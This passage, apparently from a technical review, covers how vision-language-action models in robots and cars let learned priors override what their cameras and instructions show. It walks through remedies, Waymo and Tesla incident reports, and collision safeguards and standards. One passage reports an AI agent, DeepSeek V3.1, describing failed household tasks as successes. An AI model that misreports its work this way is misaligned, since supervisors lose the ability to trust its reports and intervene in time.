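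BayesVLA did better on the researchers' own pick-and-place benchmark, succeeding in 84 percent of trials with familiar objects and 56 percent with new ones, compared with 48 and 38 percent for π0.5. After one demonstration of each new task, however, the two performed about equally on new objects, with 80 percent for BayesVLA and 82 percent for π0.5. A version whose movement network learned in a single stage matched the full system on familiar objects. It fell clearly behind only when the container was new, succeeding in 48 percent of trials compared with 60 percent for the full system.

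### Predicting the next view before the path

Park and Shim restructure a driving model so that the part that outputs the path receives no speed, history or route command. A 0.5-billion-parameter language model takes in features from three front cameras, the ego state, the past path and the command, and predicts the camera features three seconds ahead. A small diffusion network then refines random noise into six waypoints, using only the current and predicted features. Park and Shim call this an inverse kinematics network, by loose analogy with computing a robot's joint movements from its start and end positions.

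With V for the current camera features, V′ for the real future ones and V̂ for the predicted ones, the two parts compute

V̂ = w(V, e, c)

T̂ = h(V, V̂)

and the training loss is

L = |V′ − V̂|² + |T − T̂|²

The first term addresses the weak learning signal in driving data, because the future view contains visual details to predict in every frame, even when the car drives straight.

In ablations on nuScenes, the average path error was 0.06 metres for the full design and 0.07 metres when the language model reconstructed the current view instead of predicting the future one. The error rose to 0.16 metres when direct regression replaced the diffusion network. When a small network produced the path directly from the language model's internal state, the error was 0.31 metres, the same as for the model trained without visual input. Predicting the future view helped most in turns, where the scene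 ahead changes quickly.

These figures measure only the distance from a recorded path. Park and Shim did not repeat their obstacle test for the ablated versions, so it is unclear which component made the full design respond more than the three other models. OpenDriveVLA, the same-sized model in that comparison, also uses a different visual encoder.

NAVSIM, a benchmark that runs each planned path in a short simulation and scores safety and progress, allows a fairer comparison. Park and Shim retrained OpenDriveVLA with their own encoder, data and schedule. The retrained model scored 70.2 on NAVSIM's second version, and their own design scored 90.6. A small network with ego state but no cameras scored 64.0, so the 20-point gain probably reflects better use of the images. Reinforcement learning contributed only 1.3 points of that gain, and in DriveMind it did not reduce the dependence on driving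 text.

### How ego state can still reach the path

Park and Shim argue that their path network cannot fit the usual path without using visual features, because both of its inputs are visual. But one of those inputs, V̂, comes from a language model that also receives the speed, the past path and the command, so ego state can still reach the path network through it.

Some of this influence is legitimate, since the view three seconds ahead depends on how fast the car is going. But the same connection could carry a finished path that has nothing to do with the scene. The path consists of 12 numbers, while V̂ has 540 tokens of 896 numbers each, about 484,000 in all. Changing 12 of these numbers by 1 each would add only 0.000025 to the prediction's mean squared error, which was already around 0.02. Because the losses train both parts together, the path loss would favor encoding the path this way,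 and the prediction loss would barely penalize it.

One of Park and Shim's results fits this explanation. Frames with better predictions of the future tended to have slightly worse paths, though the correlation was weak. If the path depended on accurate predictions, these frames should have had better paths. Park and Shim suggest another possible explanation, that some scenes are hard to predict but easy to drive through, and that the path network uses only part of V̂.

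The same analysis casts doubt on the path error of 0.06 metres in the main results. It covers 5,869 of the 6,019 validation frames, but the average path errors it reports for four groups of frames range from 0.55 to 0.72 metres, about ten times as high.

Mirroring the motion history while leaving the images unchanged, as in DriveMind, would test directly for the leak. If the planned manoeuvre reversed, the old shortcut would still be active. A leak would not rule out visual grounding, because the path network also receives the current camera features directly. The network could respond to a pasted vehicle while still getting its default path from V̂.

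AdaptiveAD, Tang and colleagues' planner, withholds ego state from its scene encoder, so the car's speed cannot shape the representation of the road. One branch plans from this scene representation and another from ego state, and a fusion module combines their outputs late in the network. The module may learn to favour the ego branch, because that branch is right in most training frames. Park and Shim's design has no such branch, but its path network receives features that ego state has already influenced.

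The obstacle test did not include AdaptiveAD. Halving the reported speed, as Tang and colleagues did, measures how much a planner depends on ego state. A planner could do well on that measure and still fail to brake for a lorry.

### Learning movements without images

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, remove the images during part of training, so that the policy has to connect words with movements. They began with a diagnostic on short commands such as "move upward to approach the target". The instruction and the arm's state stayed fixed while the researchers removed the image or replaced it. They later tested a policy pretrained without images, again in 100 cases per condition:

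| Training and test input | Moved in the commanded direction (%) | Cosine with the demonstrated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, matching image | 98 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary training, no image | 63 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary training, unrelated image of the same scene | 66 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary training, image from the opposite movement | 35 | 0.03 |
| Trained without images, no image | 99 | 0.85 |
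| Trained without images, arm state from the opposite movement | 95 | 0.80 |

When the image conflicted with the command, the ordinary policy moved against the command about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random movement, so the image often overrode the instruction. The test is slightly ambiguous because the substituted image may show the target in the opposite direction, which would make the command "move upward to approach the target" contradict itself.

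Lin and colleagues built their training data from 9,560 demonstrations in DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. A VLM divided the demonstrations into short segments and described the movement in each one without identifying objects or describing their appearance. Human annotators kept 33,116 of the 56,899 segments. The policy first learns to predict the actions in these segments from the description and the arm's state, with the images masked. It then trains on ordinary tasks with images.

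As a control, other policies were pretrained on the same segments with the images restored. The policies were tested on three real tasks: pressing one of four buttons, putting a book in one of three positions and placing a drink in one of nine cells. Each task used the same starting scene for every goal, so the robot needed the instruction to know which goal to choose. A policy with no pretraining succeeded in 38.3 percent of trials, one pretrained with images in 48.3 percent, one pretrained without images in 81.7 percent, and one pretrained on a mix of both in 83.3 percent. The large gain from pretraining without images suggests that the robot followed the instruction more often.

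The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence than they seem. Lin and colleagues tested the pretrained policy with its images masked and created the conflict through the arm's state. They did not repeat the test with a conflicting image after the policy had learned to use its cameras, when the original problem could return.

### Making visual cues unreliable during training

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two tasks, each with its own visual cue, such as a camera viewpoint or a background colour. They then swapped the cues and measured how often the robot attempted the task that matched the cue instead of the instruction.

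To find where the cue takes effect, they compared the internal state h of the action tokens with two reference states. One, c_task, comes from training examples of the requested task, and the other, c_cue, from examples with the cue now in view. The action margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

It is positive when h is closer to the state that goes with the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, its rank correlation with the rate of shortcuts was 0.83.

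The researchers then used attention knockout, which stops action tokens from attending to one type of input in one layer. Blocking the image in early layers generally moved h away from the cue, so the shortcut entered in those layers. In SmolVLA, attention to the instruction in later layers moved h back towards the requested task. In models prone to the shortcut, this correction was weak or was in the wrong direction.

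Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the averaged image features. The loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task

The classifier learns to lower L_task, while the visual part of the network receives the same gradient with its sign reversed and learns to raise L_task. The features that reveal the task therefore keep changing during training, which makes the instruction the more dependable signal. The method does not remove the cue, since a newly trained probe could still predict the task from the image features after training.

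For two LIBERO tasks filmed from very different viewpoints, the results in percent without and with scrubbing were:

| Policy | Success with swapped cues | Followed the cue |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 |

Scrubbing clearly improved results on a counterfactual test. SmolVLA's gain, however, reflects general robustness, because it never followed the cue even before scrubbing. For π0.5, scrubbing worked with two random seeds but failed with a third, where the model still followed the cue about 90 percent of the time. On a real two-armed robot, one SmolVLA variant had always followed the combination of cup colour and background. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction in all 40 trials with swapped cues, though this result comes from one training run.

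Directly penalising attention to the image worked much less well for the π models. π0 still followed the cue in 68 percent of trials, although language accounted for more than 90 percent of the influence on its internal state by Gerigk and colleagues' measure. The measure can evidently be high even when a policy mostly ignores the instruction.

*CofactVLA* (2026) is also designed to stop vision from overriding language. It reduces covariance in the network's internal features and applies an orthogonal projection to the actions. In general, such a projection removes the part of one vector that points along another. The paper reports strong results in simulation and on real robots, with particular robustness to moving visual distractors. But a distractor leaves the correct movement unchanged, so this robustness doesn't show that the robot would change its movement when the request or the target's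 position changes. The method also cannot supply concepts that the underlying VLM has not learned, and it can still fail when the arm blocks the camera.

### Why fixing the scene shortcut can worsen the instruction shortcut

Several of these methods strengthen the link between instruction and action without specifying what that link should be. Take ten equally common tasks in one scene whose objects never move. A policy that memorises one movement per instruction has

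I(a; l | v) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits

which is the maximum possible. A policy that locates each object reaches the same value. A loss that rewards this quantity, as LangForce's derivation proposes, therefore has no reason to prefer visual grounding to an instruction shortcut.

Task scrubbing has the same gap. In its tests, each instruction kept its usual destination and only the cue changed, so the robot could succeed by moving left whenever the instruction contained the word "left". Scrubbing also makes image features a less stable indicator of the task, and in ordinary data those features include object positions. If the target then moves, a policy trained with scrubbing might rely even more on the location it associates with the target's name.

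Pretraining without images carries a similar risk because it teaches the policy to map words and arm state directly to movement. Lin and colleagues reduce the risk by describing movements instead of naming objects. "Move left" means the same thing in every scene, but the movement needed to "pick up the mug" depends on where the mug is. The risk returns during fine-tuning if the mug is always in the same place.

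Some evidence suggests that the trade-off is real. CAG made π0.5 reach a moved can of soup less often, and policies trained on RoboFollow's scenes, where the policy has to use the instruction, still went to the wrong object after a swap. But neither result comes from the training methods described here, and BayesVLA did slightly better after position changes than the other policies in its comparison. The other manipulation methods need to be tested both with moved objects and with changed requests.

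### Data needs and losses on ordinary tasks

The methods differ widely in what they require and in how they affect performance on unaltered tasks:

| Method | Additional data or labels | Ordinary performance, without → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| LangForce | None | LIBERO success: 96.5% → 98.4% |
| BayesVLA | A pretrained grasp model; extra robot data for its best LIBERO-PRO results | LIBERO Object success: 99%, level with other VLAs |
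| Park and Shim's design | None, since the future frames come from the same drives | nuScenes question answering: 58.4% → 56.4%, against OpenDriveVLA |
| LA4VLA, mixed pretraining | 33,116 described and checked segments | LIBERO success: 92.9% → 95.8% |
| Task scrubbing, π0 | Task labels | Two LIBERO tasks: 70% → 69%; block placing: 94% → 85% |
| Task scrubbing, π0.5 | Task labels | Two LIBERO tasks: 66% → 45%; block placing: 97% → 57% |

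Task scrubbing has the strongest counterfactual results and the largest losses. It adds almost no computation, but its weight w needs tuning for each model and setting. Gerigk and colleagues chose w partly by how well the policy did with swapped cues, so their figures are probably somewhat optimistic, and they have no reliable way to choose it from ordinary performance alone. An engineer would therefore have to know which cue is misleading the policy and build a test for it before tuning w. The experiments used only two tasks at a time. With hundreds of tasks, many features that identify a task are ones the robot needs, such as the presence of a drawer.

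LangForce is easier to adopt because it works with existing data. Its two token orders share the image computation, which would otherwise account for most of the extra training work. Park and Shim's model takes about 344 milliseconds per plan on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 5 metres in that time. Most of the delay comes from the 50 refinement steps in the path network.

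For a robot with a few known tasks, extra demonstrations may be the easier remedy. In Fang and colleagues' real-robot trials, adding just two demonstrations of each alternative task made a large difference. But demonstrations cannot cover every combination for a fleet that has to handle thousands of objects in unfamiliar homes. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more ambiguous scenes, but they expect shortcuts to arise in parts of even a broad dataset.

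## Safety consequences in robotics and driving

No training method described so far removes overrides completely, so a machine that runs on a VLA may act on a prior while someone is in its way. Whether that person gets hurt depends on the machine's speed and on whether anything else stops it in time. Researchers have tested the override itself far more thoroughly than what happens after it.

### From override to harm

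Suppose a kitchen robot has always found the mug beside the sink. Today the mug is on the table, and someone is wiping the worktop where it used to be. The robot is told to "pick up the mug". There is strong evidence that the arm may head for the sink, because most of the policies that Zhang, Li and colleagues tested nearly always went to a moved object's old position.

None of these experiments placed a hand or a dummy in that spot, so how the arm would respond to one is an inference. The policy might stop or swerve because the hand looks unfamiliar. But in Chen and colleagues' trials, π0.5 tracked a wrong object near the familiar position, so the policy could also use the camera images to guide the gripper onto the hand. Action chunks also delay any response. An arm that moves at half a metre per second and executes ten steps of 0.05 seconds between images travels 25 centimetres before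 a new image can change its motion.

The most direct evidence that a car might keep its speed towards an unexpected obstacle comes from Park and Shim's test, where pasting a vehicle close ahead barely changed the paths of three existing models. However, the models may not have encoded the vehicle. Inferring that a real car would follow such a path until it hit something also requires assuming that nothing between the planner and the brakes would intervene.

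If nothing does, a short delay is enough to cause a serious crash. A car with speed v, reaction time t and constant braking a needs a stopping distance of

v · t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres to stop. If an obstacle is that far away and the planner holds its speed for one more second, the car travels another 15 metres and has only 3.75 metres left for braking. It then hits the obstacle at √(225 − 45) ≈ 13.4 metres per second, or 48 km/h.

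A written reason can do harm by reassuring a person who would otherwise have intervened. Rewriting the reasons given by several driving VLAs only weakly affected their paths, so a stated reason may not show what the vehicle will do. Household agents also give false reassurance, as when DeepSeek V3.1 reported its failed swaps as successes. These studies did not measure whether supervisors read such text, trust it or react more slowly because of it, so the resulting harm is inferred. The risk seems greatest for a remote operator who approves plans in advance, because a driver has little time to read anything.

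### School buses, floodwater and poor visibility

US vehicle makers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. The official evidence described here is therefore about cars, and the explanations in recall reports come from the manufacturers.

The closest published case to an override involves Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car passed in front of a bus that, according to the agency, had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out and its front crossing arm extended.

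Waymo explained a related fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Some cars stopped correctly for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed the system to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, which sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and made it move off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to this behaviour.

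In these cases, an inference about the bus outweighed a visible signal to remain stopped. This resembles a prior overriding an observation, but Waymo attributed it to the new prediction method and the priority given to clearing the way, and did not mention a learned prior. The prediction may also have used current observations, such as the bus's movement, which would make it more a misjudgement of the scene than an expectation formed independently of the scene.

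Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA later reviewed happened after Waymo finished updating the software in November 2025. NHTSA is now examining whether the update was adequate. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is studying incidents in Austin, Texas, including two from January 2026, and has not yet determined their probable cause.

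A different weakness appeared on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives no further cause. The car detected the water, so its perception did not fail completely. The system may have judged the water too shallow to matter, or its rules may have required it to slow down when it should have stopped.

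In two other Waymo cases, the car could have benefited from a stronger expectation. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision at an intersection where a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. A driver would normally assume the officer was still there. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. NHTSA noted that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Before the child appeared, the car had no direct observation for a prior to override, but the surroundings were a reason to expect children in the road. The published facts don't establish whether the car had already slowed enough for those surroundings.

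Like many research models, Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras alone. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the regulator NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. The system either did not detect that its view had deteriorated or warned the driver only just before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's records in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. As NHTSA describes them, these are perception failures. A planner that assumed a clear road whenever it lost sight of a vehicle would behave the same way, but NHTSA has not alleged that FSD does this.

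The Tesla crashes are also the closest official evidence that operators can be falsely reassured. NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to intervene. The warnings in those crashes were missing or late, whereas a VLA's written explanation could actively suggest that all is well.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

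On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited the cars' repeated entries into construction zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May.

Four groups of events in 2026 led to the ban:

| Date | Entries into closed freeway areas | Waymo's response |
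|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| May 18 | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again; updated the software in June |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | 3 | Stopped freeway driving nationwide after California's order |

The most detailed explanation of a cause covers only the first 13 events. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo stated that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between cones. Waymo explained that the system had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. A passenger quoted by SFist (2026) described a Waymo car accelerating to highway speed among construction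 trucks while police chased it.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of the cars in the autumn events as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The November 6 update was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but three days later three cars drove past cones. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) also describes this incident.

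None of these accounts attributes the entries to a learned prior. Waymo's explanation does not specify how many events involved a perception failure (not recognising a closure) or a decision error (giving another hazard too much priority). Because closures are rare in ordinary driving, a model could learn to expect open freeway lanes, and that expectation could produce the same behaviour. But so could a poor cone detector or a badly set penalty in a hand-written planner.

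Internal recordings could distinguish between these explanations. If the perception system had marked the lane as closed and the planner still chose it, poor detection would not explain the error. Engineers could then replay the scene without the other hazard. If the car stayed out of the lane, the hazard had caused the wrong choice. If it entered anyway, they would have more reason to suspect a default expectation that the lane was open.

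On November 19, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed lanes. Waymo says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. It was still working on a permanent remedy when Rivers (2026) reported on the recall in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

By Waymo's account, its overall crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. According to Claims Journal, the company says its technology outperforms comparable human benchmarks and greatly reduces crashes that cause injuries. Rivers repeats the company's figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

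That figure predates the autumn events and probably reflects city streets more than freeways, because Waymo launched freeway rides only in November 2025 (Parks, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything also does not affect the crash rate. The fleet could therefore be safer than human drivers on average and still handle closures badly. These accounts do not include the number of closures that the cars passed correctly, which would be needed to measure how badly.

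### How deployed systems differ from research models

Most of the driving models in the experiments receive a few camera images and some text, and researchers score their output paths directly. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, which measure distance rather than infer it from images. The company's filings refer to separate functions for predicting what other road users will do and for avoiding collisions, along with maps, weather-related restrictions and remote assistance. They don't establish whether a large pretrained model chose the car's path in any of the incidents.

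A failure rate measured on a research model cannot predict how often a deployed car will fail. The obstacle that barely changed Alpamayo-R1's planned path was pasted into a camera image, whereas a real stopped lorry would also produce strong lidar and radar signals. A separate braking function could respond to those signals even if the planner did not.

However, more sensors help mainly with perception failures. In the flood and school-bus cases, the cars had responded to the water or the bus before they drove on, so another sensor confirming the hazard might not have helped. A remote assistant can help a car that has detected a problem and requested advice, but a car that confidently enters a closed lane may not request it. Waymo's June remedy included expanded remote assistance for cars that have already entered a freeway construction zone, which limits the consequences but does not prevent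 the entry.

### Safeguards that work when grounding fails

An independent collision check measures the distance to the nearest object in the planned path and brakes when that distance falls below the stopping distance plus a margin. It needs its own sensor, or at least its own processing, because if it used the VLM's internal features, a single perception failure could disable both the planner and the check. In the earlier example, such a check would start braking at about 26 metres even if the planner predicted a clear road.

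The school-bus recall offers weak field evidence for this kind of layering. Waymo stated that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional as the cars passed the buses, and no collisions resulted. The lack of collisions does not show how often the layer prevented one, since perhaps no child stepped out. A collision check also cannot enforce every rule of the road. A closed lane may be empty for hundreds of metres, and the check would not trigger braking until the car approached a worker or a truck.

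For robot arms, the international technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets out two suitable protections, which the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 incorporates. One is to keep the moving arm far enough from people that it can stop before they touch it. In simplified form, the required distance is

S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the reaction time, t_s the stopping time and d_s the distance the robot travels while stopping. C allows for measurement error and for how far a hand can reach before the sensor detects it. Take a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second and an arm moving at 1 metre per second. The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds, then stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. With C at 0.2 metres,

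S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres

These quantities don't depend on why the arm is moving, so the protection works equally well when the arm is heading to the wrong place. However, a household robot that stopped whenever someone came within a metre would be of little use.

The other protection limits force and speed so that contact does not injure people. The technical specification limits the clamping force on a hand to 140 newtons. Halving the arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, which reduces the force of an impact. In the sink example, the gripper might still close on the person's hand, but the drive would stop when the force reached the limit. Force limits offer much less protection if the robot is holding a knife or a pan of hot oil.

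The safeguard that most directly targets priors overriding observations is to stop the robot when its inputs conflict. For example, a separate detector locates the mug the user asked for, and the controller halts the arm if the gripper is heading somewhere else. *DeRail* found that a policy may ignore an instruction to remain still, so the stop signal has to go straight to the controller.

A monitor that stops the robot when it detects a prior overriding an observation can cause many needless stops. Suppose such overrides occur in 1 percent of grasps, and the monitor catches 90 percent of them but also halts 2 percent of correct grasps. In 1,000 grasps, it stops 9 overrides, misses 1 and interrupts about 20 correct grasps, so more than two thirds of its stops are false alarms. This may be acceptable for a robot arm on a bench, but stopping in a live freeway lane is itself dangerous, so a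 car would need to slow down and find a safe place to stop.

Operators can also keep a system out of situations it handles badly. After the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to avoid faster roads at risk of flooding, and it has now stopped using freeways entirely. These restrictions protect people whatever the cause of the failure, but they make the service smaller.

California's new rules similarly let local emergency officials send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone, which driverless cars must then avoid or leave (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). A car can comply even if its cameras don't detect any of the cones, but only if an official has marked the zone.

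Targeted software fixes have a weaker record so far. Waymo recorded 11 more entries into closed lanes within five months of the June update, and the school-bus incidents continued after the November 2025 update. The updates did not solve the problem, but without exposure figures it is unclear whether they reduced the rate of incidents.

### What standards and vehicle rules accept as proof

ISO 10218 mainly requires evidence that the protective functions work, such as measured stopping times and contact forces. A manufacturer can meet those requirements without showing that the robot reaches for the right mug. That focus makes sense for preventing injury, but it leaves out harms that involve no excessive speed or force, such as handing someone the wrong medicine.

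For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the intended function is inadequate for the situation. A planner that works as designed but ignores a rare obstacle fits this description. The standard calls for developers to identify conditions that trigger such failures and test the system under them. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Both standards leave developers considerable freedom in choosing tests, so a counterfactual scene test could count as evidence without being required.

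The US recalls show a more reactive approach. The three Waymo recall reports, on buses, floodwater and the earlier freeway entries, concern defects that became apparent after the cars were in service, and none lists a federal safety standard that the cars had violated. California's new rules add stricter safety-readiness criteria for permits and broader data reporting. A counterfactual test could serve as evidence of readiness.

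NHTSA can also demand technical evidence during an investigation. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, it asked for detection distances in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and for the time between detecting poor visibility and alerting the driver. It also requested renderings showing the planned path and relevant road users. The renderings would be especially useful for identifying an override, because they could show that a car had detected a vehicle and still planned to drive through it.

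A counterfactual scene test for a permit would have to be stricter than the research versions. Each pair of scenes would have to require different actions, such as stopping before cones that appear in only one scene. Each pair would also need a control edit of similar size that should not change the action. Engineers would have to alter the camera, lidar and radar data consistently or use real objects on a test track, where they could repeat the same approach with and without cones.

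If a system passes n independent pairs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate for scenes of that kind is about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 failure-free pairs, and a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Even the most responsive model in Park and Shim's obstacle test failed to slow in more than a third of samples.

Developers should test the planner alone as well as the complete vehicle, because an emergency brake can stop the car and hide the fact that the planner ignored the obstacle. They also need to repeat the test for each software release. Waymo's cars already had a feature for clearing the way, but they began driving away from school buses only after an update to how they predicted other road users' behavior.
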